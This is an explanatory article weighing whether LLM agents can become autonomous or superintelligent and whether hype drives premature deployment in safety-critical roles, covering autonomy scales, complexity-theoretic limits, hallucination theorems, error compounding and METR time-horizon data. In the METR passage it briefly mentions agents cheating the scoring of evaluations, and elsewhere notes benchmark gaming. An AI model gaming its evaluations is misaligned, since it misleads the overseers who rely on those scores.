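# Can agents built on large language models become autonomous and superintelligent, and does hype put them to work too early?

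## What is being disputed, and what is an LLM agent?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on LLMs. Since about 2023, companies have also been selling LLMs as agents, which are systems that can run programs, browse websites and change files as well as answer questions. A person may watch an agent closely, now and then, or not at all.

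Debate about these agents mixes two questions. The first is whether agents built on LLMs can come to act on their own and outdo people at nearly all intellectual work. The second is whether inflated beliefs about agents now push companies and governments to use them in jobs where a mistake can kill somebody. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, contains support for both sides. It says agents have become "increasingly capable and reliable" over the past year but are still prone to basic errors that limit their use in many settings.

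### How developers make an LLM

Developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "She spread butter on the", a decent model gives "toast" a high probability and "lawnmower" a tiny one. In training, the penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights, which are its billions of internal numbers, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across the whole body of text. The network learns rules of grammar and facts about geography to the extent that they lower the penalty, without anyone programming them in.

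Nearly all current LLMs use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Its central operation, attention, calculates how much each token in the input should count when the network processes another token. Some recent models are hybrids, so a theorem about transformers may not hold for every LLM. In Kimi K3, a very large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, only a quarter of the layers use full attention.

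After this stage, a model can continue text but may not respond usefully. For example, it may follow a question with three more questions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses. Often they also ask people to rank its answers and train a second model to predict the rankings. They then use that model's scores in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, to shift the LLM towards answers that people prefer.

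For agents, the training that matters most is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes SWE-bench, a set of test problems that illustrates this kind of checking. It draws on 2,294 real code changes from 12 Python projects. Each problem pairs the description of an issue with tests that the agent does not see and that pass only after a correct fix. When training uses a check like this, a model can attempt a task many times, and the attempts that pass become more likely in future, without a human having to judge them.

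Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, credit much of the recent progress of agents to this kind of training. They also warn that software is more the exception than the rule, because a program can verify the output and errors surface fast. Legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it, and a long-range plan has no known correct answer to check it against. This is a reason to be careful when extrapolating from coding to other work.

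### From a model to an agent

On its own, an LLM turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when other software treats some of that text as commands, carries them out and feeds back the results. Reid and colleagues describe a loop of planning, acting and observing, and they do not count a system without the loop as an agent. They call the software that runs the loop the harness and the software that supplies tools and memory the scaffold. Usage varies a good deal, though. "Scaffold" can refer to all of this software, and "harness" is common when the purpose is to test a model.

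Suppose a shop's website charges for delivery twice whenever a customer enters a discount code, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. *How OpenAI Codex Works*, from the newsletter ByteByteGo, describes the pattern below for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

On the first pass, the scaffold sends the model the programmer's request and a list of tools for searching, opening and editing files and running the tests. The model outputs a command to run the tests. The scaffold runs them, and one fails because a basket that should cost £24 comes to £28. The scaffold adds this result to the text so far.

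On the second pass, the model receives all that text again and outputs a search for "delivery" and a command to open the matching files. The scaffold returns their contents. One function adds £4 when it totals the basket, and another adds £4 when it applies the discount.

On the third pass, the model outputs an edit that deletes the extra line and a command to rerun the tests. The scaffold applies the edit, runs the tests, and reports that they all pass. The model then produces a message with no command in it, saying that the bug is fixed. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that such a message marks the end of the loop and returns control to the user.

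The model's weights don't change during the job. Its only record of the job is the text that the scaffold keeps sending back. That text gets longer with every pass, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the Codex loop needs special strategies to manage it. Tomorrow's session will start from the same model, with no record of the delivery charges unless the scaffold has saved some notes.

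The scaffold also affects how well the model does. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early system for fixing code, gave the model a purpose-built file viewer, editor and search tool, so it could pick from a small set of suitable commands instead of the thousands available on a raw command line. Tests check only the cases they cover. If the new code fails for a customer with a 100% discount and no test tries that, the loop ends with the bug still in place.

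### Autonomy is something designers grant

The scaffold could have been set to stop and ask the programmer before it touched the file. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. The paper treats this as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. Its five levels are named after the user's role.

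| Level | User's role | The delivery bug at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The programmer hunts for the fault and asks the agent for help with single steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share a plan and divide the work, and the programmer can take over at any moment |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the programmer how delivery charges ought to work |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the programmer only if it is stuck, needs a password or is about to publish the fix |
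| 5 | Observer | The agent repairs and publishes, and the programmer can read the log or press an emergency off-switch |

Scales like this are older than LLMs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces them to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the car scale directly. Their top level is for a system "able to perform all tasks without oversight or control". The word "able" makes competence part of the definition, whereas the top level in Feng and colleagues' scale describes only what the designers permit. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That can be true if full autonomy requires competence, even if people already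 leave less capable agents running unattended.

Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent with much autonomy but little ability, which works through sums in the background all day without supervision, using a calculator as its only tool. They also describe an agent with high ability but little autonomy, which does well on benchmarks but has to consult its user before each action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings. They grade an agent's power to affect the world separately from its autonomy, and they give the same rank to an agent with slight powers in the physical world and one with comprehensive control of a simulation.

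Autonomy and ability are not entirely separate. Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy by the least user involvement with which it still reaches a set success rate, so a weak agent would get a low level on hard tasks even if its designers let it act freely. *Defining AI Agents* also cites an earlier framework, by Morris and colleagues, in which higher autonomy comes with greater general ability. The two views are largely compatible if ability makes autonomy worth granting, but someone still has to grant it and can do so too soon.

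### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a system about as able as people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ on which people and how much of the work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) objects that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for them with the kinds of test that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% on that measure and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas.

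In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that current LLMs do. According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the essay for their own university, they set out the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, which Alan Turing's imitation game tests; in one such test in 2025, people took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is making revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any human has done. They argue that leading models have passed the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would ask more of AI than we ask of one another. They also do not count autonomy as part of intelligence.

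The two careful definitions therefore lead to opposite answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) attributes this to the well-educated-adult standard, which demands parity across the whole range of mental abilities, whereas LLMs are brilliant at some and deficient in others. The case of severe amnesia gives both sides some support on whether such deficiencies should disqualify LLMs. A person with severe amnesia is still intelligent, which favors Chen and colleagues, but their critics could reply that few hospitals would put that person in charge of a ward.

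Among those critics, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, criticizes the philosophy behind the claims, functionalism, which judges a mind by what it does. Evidence can settle the dispute over benchmarks, since an agent either copes with unfamiliar work or fails at it, but the dispute over functionalism could continue whatever the results.

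Superintelligence is a much higher bar. It means a system far better than the best people in nearly every intellectual field. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, raises the bar further. It requires a system that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that would finish in a tenth of the time or less. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it falls far short of superintelligence because it does nothing else.

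They ground the idea in a formula from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the authors. It scores an agent π across every task μ that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V is the agent's expected reward in the task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count more. No one can compute K in general, and Genewein and colleagues use the formula to picture intelligence as a continuum on which the human level is one point among many, not to measure anything. They think it unlikely that machines would stop near that point, since people can copy software exactly, speed it up and pool what its copies have learned. This argument is about machines in general and does not establish that LLMs can go beyond the human level.

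### Three claims about the route

People who say that LLMs lead to superintelligence may mean any of three things, and critics often treat an argument against one as an argument against all three.

The boldest claim is that scale alone will produce superintelligence, using the same methods with bigger networks, more data and more chips. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to work at Meta, has denied this for years. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) calls his view "more or less consensus" and says it is rare to find anybody who still believes in scale alone. This is a journalist's impression, not a survey, but prominent defenders of the claim are hard to name.

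"Scaling" often includes more than size. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, which would mean a factor of 10 billion over a decade. They multiply the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), rising investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). Without the algorithmic gains, the factor over a decade is roughly 550,000. Those gains come from new research, so a forecast that uses the larger number assumes that researchers will keep finding more efficient algorithms.

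A more moderate claim is that LLMs will get there with additions such as scaffolds, tools, reinforcement learning and whatever further training developers devise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, discuss this in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the answer isn't clear, but point out that critics once said LLMs could think only in a single pass, and that models now produce long chains of reasoning and then review them. That is a fair reply to one old objection, though it has little bearing on the obstacles that remain. The dispute is also partly about words. If somebody adds a memory that truly learns from experience, one side will call the result an improved LLM and the other will call it the new design they had been asking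 for.

The remaining claim, which requires the least of LLMs themselves, is that LLM agents will help people find whatever does reach superintelligence, even if that is something other than an LLM. This could happen even if LeCun is right about LLMs, because an agent can speed up experiments without being superintelligent or able to become so. Genewein and colleagues treat such recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with scaling, a change of paradigm and large collectives of agents, and they expect that several could run at once. They also say that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows where friction will slow it.

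If scale alone were enough, scale with additions would presumably be enough too. But showing that scale alone is not enough would not refute the other two claims.

### The positions, and why the dispute has two halves

A safety-critical role is one in which a wrong output or action can cause death, injury or comparable harm. The term describes the job rather than the model, so connecting an LLM to a drug pump is very different from having the same LLM suggest a diagnosis for a doctor to review. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, list medical diagnosis and the control of critical infrastructure among the settings where fabricated answers most undermine a fully autonomous agent. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) describes another case, emergency translation, where the belief that AI is superhuman can lead well-meaning organisations to adopt machine translation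 to offer "something rather than nothing", even though a system that supports a language may not support it well.

| Question | Holder | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Are LLMs already generally intelligent? | Chen and colleagues | Yes, by the standards we apply to individual people |
| | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | No, because high benchmark scores are not real-world flexibility |
| Will scale alone reach superintelligence? | Yann LeCun, as Semafor reports | No, and it will not reach AGI either |
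| Will LLMs with additions reach it? | Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Unclear, but old limits keep falling and another approach may succeed soon |
| Will AI help to find the route? | Genewein and colleagues | It could, and could greatly speed up progress, but nobody knows where friction will set in |
| Should LLM agents work without supervision now? | Zou and colleagues | Not in complex real-world settings, where people should stay involved |

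The claim in the last row can be true whatever the answers above it. Deployment is premature when it comes before adequate evidence that a system is fit for the role, so it depends on what the people in charge knew at the time. A hospital that lets an untested agent handle its prescriptions has acted too early, even if the agent later proves better than its doctors. The hospital would be reckless even if Chen and colleagues were entirely right about intelligence. Reid and colleagues add that an agent that can succeed at a task may not succeed every time, as many jobs require.

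Someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end can also use one sensibly now. For high-stakes expert work, Feng and colleagues recommend their lowest level of autonomy, at which the person plans and decides and the agent helps on request. Zou and colleagues recommend much the same for healthcare and finance, though their position paper argues from examples and reports no trial of its own. Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee sensible use, however. *Defining AI Agents* warns that people may rely too heavily on agents even at low levels of autonomy, and Feng and colleagues worry that a bored approver will approve everything.

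## Do mathematical limits on transformers rule out autonomous agents?

Several researchers claim to have proved that LLMs cannot do certain things, no matter how well future models do on tests. If one of these proofs covered the work that companies want from agents, it would settle much of the dispute without field trials. Most of the disagreement is about whether the proofs' assumptions fit real agents.

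### The cost of a single pass

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, start from how much arithmetic a transformer does. Attention relates each of the N tokens in an input to all the others, making about N² pairs. The network represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width, so each pair takes about d multiplications. One pass over the input therefore takes on the order of N² · d operations, whatever the text is about. They counted 109,243,372,873 operations when a small Llama model read 17 tokens, whether the text was a request to explain renewable energy or an algebra problem.

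Some tasks need more steps than a model performs in one pass, so it cannot complete them in that pass. The paper's theorem follows from this limit. If a prompt of N tokens contains a task of size n, where n is smaller than N, and the task takes on the order of n³ steps or more, an LLM or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". The paper also counts a right answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by luck.

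They conclude that agents cannot carry out such tasks and that a second agent cannot check the work. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A checker would have to go through 19!/2 trips, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, to confirm the shortest trip through 20 cities by comparing it with every alternative. They see similar trouble in airline scheduling and software verification, and they call for extreme care wherever accuracy matters.

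The principle is correct, but the examples support it badly. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes n³ multiplications. The prompt has to contain both tables, so N is at least 2n², and one pass performs N² · d operations, which is at least 4n⁴ · d. For two 100-by-100 tables, the job takes a million multiplications, while one pass performs at least 400 million times d operations. A model may still get the product wrong, but not because it has too few operations. The salesman example assumes a checker that tries every trip, but a standard exact method needs roughly n² · 2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 20 cities that is about 420 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

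A bigger gap between the theorem and agents is that an LLM makes a new pass for every token it writes, and an agent may write many thousands of tokens in one job. Sikka and Sikka discuss reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, but don't believe the extra tokens help enough. They call this an intuition and leave the rigorous analysis for later.

One of their reasons is that each pass is still as limited as before. The same is true of a laptop's processor, which does little more in one step than add, compare or copy numbers, yet can run very demanding programs given enough steps. Their other reason, that token budgets are far too small for many complex tasks, is a better argument, although it concerns cost and engineering more than impossibility. They also accept that several LLMs together can do more than one. It is hard to see why two models that send each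 other text should avoid a limit that still applies to one model rereading its own.

### What extra steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) had already worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it writes before answering, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They state their results in complexity classes, which are sets of problems that a given kind of machine can solve within a given limit on time, memory or depth.

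A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, though the circuit may get wider as the input gets longer. Suppose somebody hides a ball under one of five cups and reads out a long list of swaps. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, so with enough swaps a network with a fixed number of layers can't track the ball. The problem becomes easy if the transformer can write down the ball's position after every swap.

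| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ | Fails on the cups once the list is long enough |
| About log n (ten, for an input of 1,000) | Nothing outside L, the problems that need only a tiny working memory | Still cannot tell in general whether one-way streets lead from A to B |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can track, and perhaps somewhat more | Solves the cups |
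| Any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n | Solves the one-way streets and systems of linear equations |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each new token records one step, and attention looks up what the machine last wrote at the current position on the tape. A computation of t steps therefore needs about t tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarizes later results showing that transformers with no limit on the chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, and therefore any program. So an LLM with unlimited output has no theoretical limits beyond those of other computers.

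Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that a transformer generating t tokens from an input of length n can compute no more than roughly what a Turing machine can in t² + n² steps. This is a more careful version of the limit Sikka and Sikka tried to establish. If a question needs a great deal of computation and the model replies in three words, the model cannot have done the computation.

The failures in the table depend on unproved conjectures that most computer scientists believe, for example that TC⁰ is smaller than the class containing the cups problem. The successes assume a slightly idealised transformer, with simplified attention and a modified way of rescaling numbers between layers. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. For an input of 10,000 tokens, n² is 100 million, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for a polynomial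 number of passes will often be impractical.

Tools can do much of that computation for the model. An agent asked to multiply two large tables can write a few lines of code and have the scaffold run them. The model still has to pick the right method, copy the data correctly and detect absurd results. Tools don't help with problems that are hard for every computer. For example, no program can decide for all programs whether they will eventually stop, even on a very fast computer.

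### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether real models use their extra tokens well, using four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps the positions of red and blue pieces on a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver restacks blocks.

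"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking switched on and off. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

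The reasoning models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks. On River Crossing it collapsed much earlier, with three pairs of people, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the full solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, the results hardly changed.

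The length of the Hanoi answer matters for what came next. To move n disks, you have to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top. If M(n) is the number of moves needed, then M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n disks take 2ⁿ − 1.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at ten per move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
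| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 |

Lawsen (2025) uses that figure of ten tokens per move in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Lawsen says Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. The solution for 12 disks fits into 64,000 tokens but the solution for 13 doesn't, so a failure on 15 disks may show only that the answer was too long to print. Lawsen also points out that the original study marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. In a small test, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

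The objection about River Crossing was right, and a later version of the Apple paper keeps only cases with fewer than six pairs. It also drops towers of more than 12 disks. But output limits can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the answer takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen admits that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models cut long answers short on purpose. Shojaee and colleagues answer this well by pointing out that at eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, which is a different failure from stopping early.

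The experiment therefore found a real weakness in how models from early 2025 carried out long procedures by hand. It didn't establish a limit on what agents can do, because Shojaee and colleagues barred tools. They compare this to a maths exam in which students must integrate without software, which is reasonable if the purpose is to test reasoning. But an employer who needed the puzzle solved would let the agent write a program. Sikka and Sikka cite the collapse in support of their argument, but writing out 2ⁿ − 1 moves takes any person or machine 2ⁿ − 1 steps. A later system completed all of the million-odd moves for 20 disks, as the next section explains.

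### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

The arguments so far concern what a finished model can compute. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that nobody could train a human-like system. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and may use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance would. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses are appropriate, for example, the program has to do only slightly better than 1%. She doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

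They prove that this problem is intractable, which means that the time and data needed to solve it grow astronomically as situations become more complex. The proof uses a puzzle from the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. Somebody supplies inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and promises that either a small, fast program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Hirahara showed that finding out which is true is intractable.

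If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could give it Hirahara's labels and test the resulting program on new ones. The labels would be predictable if the program beat chance and unpredictable if it kept failing. This would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so her learning method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is at best a "decoy", and that human-level AI is not inevitable.

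Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the step where the proof feeds Hirahara's labels to the method. The method is assumed to work on human behaviour, but these labels may have nothing to do with human behaviour, and a method that works on one can fail on the other. Guerzhoy notes that if you replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", an image collection, the same proof would show that no one can train a network to classify those photographs, which networks have done since 2012.

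The proof does restrict the data somewhat, because an efficient program must be able to generate it. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows the output of cryptographic functions, which are designed to be unpredictable. Human behaviour has much more structure. For instance, people who play chess mostly follow its rules. A learning method can exploit such structure if it has the right inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks did this for images.

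This reply seems decisive against the theorem as a proof about AGI. LLMs also predict what people will write next far better than chance, which would be odd if even a small advantage over chance were out of reach. The argument still supports a more modest conclusion, that no method learns everything and that success with human data therefore depends on the structure of the data and the method's bias. Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved AGI to be feasible, so van Rooij and colleagues can still reasonably object when companies call it inevitable, even though their theorem doesn't show that it is impossible.

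### In what sense is hallucination unavoidable?

A hallucination usually means a fluent but false statement. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines the term for use in a proof, in a formal world where every question has exactly one correct answer. Under this definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

Their argument goes back to Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all the models, including each one at every stage of its training, and all the possible questions. They then make up correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's output, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the answer to each question has to differ from the outputs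 of all the models up to that number, every model is wrong infinitely often. A single model counts as a list of one, so the result holds for any computable LLM, whatever its design or training data.

The proof is valid, but it uses no fact about LLMs except that they are computer programs, so it applies equally to a spreadsheet. It also relies on defining the correct answers after the list of models is fixed. Those answers are computable, so some program outside the list gets every one right. Models that are wrong "infinitely often" can still be wrong rarely. There are infinitely many square numbers, but they make up only 0.1% of the first million numbers, and the share keeps falling. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this argument, and warns that proofs like this one need careful discussion before anyone draws practical conclusions.

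*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that LLMs need external aids, such as searchable databases, because they cannot eliminate their own hallucinations. Databases may well help, but the theorem doesn't support this conclusion, because it also applies to an LLM with a database, which is still a computer program.

Other theorems are statistical and use different definitions. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an influential framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a "fact" is any statement that can occur in the documents a model learns from. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) limits how often an algorithm may hallucinate instead of forbidding it. Raising the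 limit makes some problems solvable, but no algorithm can solve others, whatever the limit.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, gives the most useful account for practice. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year. They show that the usual training objectives lead to some errors even if the training data contains none, and their analysis doesn't depend on transformers. But in their account a model can avoid making a false statement by answering "I don't know", which counts as a wrong answer in Xu and colleagues' formal world.

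They blame part of the problem on tests that reward guessing. Suppose a model is 10% sure of somebody's birthday. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess scores 0.1 points on average, which is better than saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses three points, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 × 3, or −2.6, and guessing beats abstaining only when the model is more than 75% sure. Such scoring would give developers a reason to train models that abstain, provided the models can estimate how sure they ought to be.

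A chatbot that doesn't know an answer can say so, but an agent that abstains halfway through a job usually has to stop and ask someone. Abstaining more often may therefore reduce false statements but also make an agent less autonomous, and an agent that always asks is safe but not useful.

### Worst cases and ordinary work

Xu and colleagues' theorem is a worst-case result, which shows that failures exist but not how common they are. Software engineers have worked with such results for decades. Because no program can tell for every program whether it will stop, engineers use checkers that settle the question for many programs and report "unknown" for the rest.

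Theorems of this kind mean that a supplier cannot truthfully guarantee an agent that answers every possible question correctly, or one that can quickly check any solution to any problem. A buyer who hears such a guarantee has reason to doubt the supplier's other claims. Worst cases also deserve more attention when an attacker can choose the requests, because a hard input that turns up once in a billion ordinary requests may then turn up every day.

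But an agent can be usefully autonomous without being perfect on every possible input. The agent that repaired the delivery charge needed to read a few files and run some tests, which is far from any of these limits. Superintelligence doesn't require perfection either, since it means outdoing the best people, who can't solve intractable problems themselves. A hospital considering letting an agent handle its prescriptions needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes, and every theorem in this section is compatible with both one error in ten prescriptions and one in ten million.

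## Do small errors make long tasks impossible?

The theorems leave open how often an agent fails at ordinary work. Yann LeCun has an argument about LLMs that bears on this directly, and it needs only school arithmetic. Let e be the probability that any one token the model writes takes its answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

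P = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. In the slides that PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes, LeCun concludes that nobody can make such models factual or control them.

The formula works equally well for the steps of an agent's job:

| Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
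| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right fails at almost two in three jobs of 100 steps. The table also supports a reply to LeCun, which is that cutting the error rate to a tenth allows ten times as many steps at the same rate of success. The formula therefore makes long tasks impossible only if the error rate stops falling.

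### What the formula assumes

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a 2026 page on a Stanford site, accepts the mathematics but lists the assumptions behind it: every token has the same chance of being wrong, errors are independent, and a wrong step can't be corrected. None of these assumptions holds in general.

Most tokens carry almost no risk of error. When the agent in the earlier example deleted the extra delivery charge, the rules of the programming language determined nearly everything it wrote, and its main risk was choosing the wrong line. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains ten real decisions, each with a 1% risk of error, and the other tokens are safe. The answer will be right 90% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried a 1% risk.

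Errors also tend to occur together. An agent that misunderstands the request may get every step wrong, while one that understands it may get every step right. Suppose every step is wrong in one job out of 100 and every step is right in the other 99. The average error rate per step is still 1%, but 99% of jobs succeed, rather than the 37% expected if errors were independent. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

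The argument's least realistic assumption about agents is that they never correct their errors. A coding agent runs tests, and when one fails, it reads the failure and tries again. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. The agent has to notice an error to fix it, which is easy when a test fails but hard when the error is a plausible but false sentence in a report.

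So the formula describes a long job that nobody checks, with a similar risk of error at every step. It doesn't show how closely the work of real agents fits that description.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known data on this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

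METR starts by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, and for some it relies on estimates. It then connects a model to a scaffold and runs it about six times on each task, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

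p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the value at which p is 0.8.

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The human times are also those of somebody new to the project, who takes longer than a colleague who knows the code.

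| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (added May 2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from the table that METR (2026) published with Time Horizon 1.1, its expanded set of tasks. In March 2026 METR lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% after correcting a modelling mistake.

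Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that growth had sped up since 2024. The January 2026 table gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives about four months. These rates conflict with the idea that compounding errors limit agents to short tasks, at least for tasks of this kind. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth partly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, an ability that LeCun's formula leaves out.

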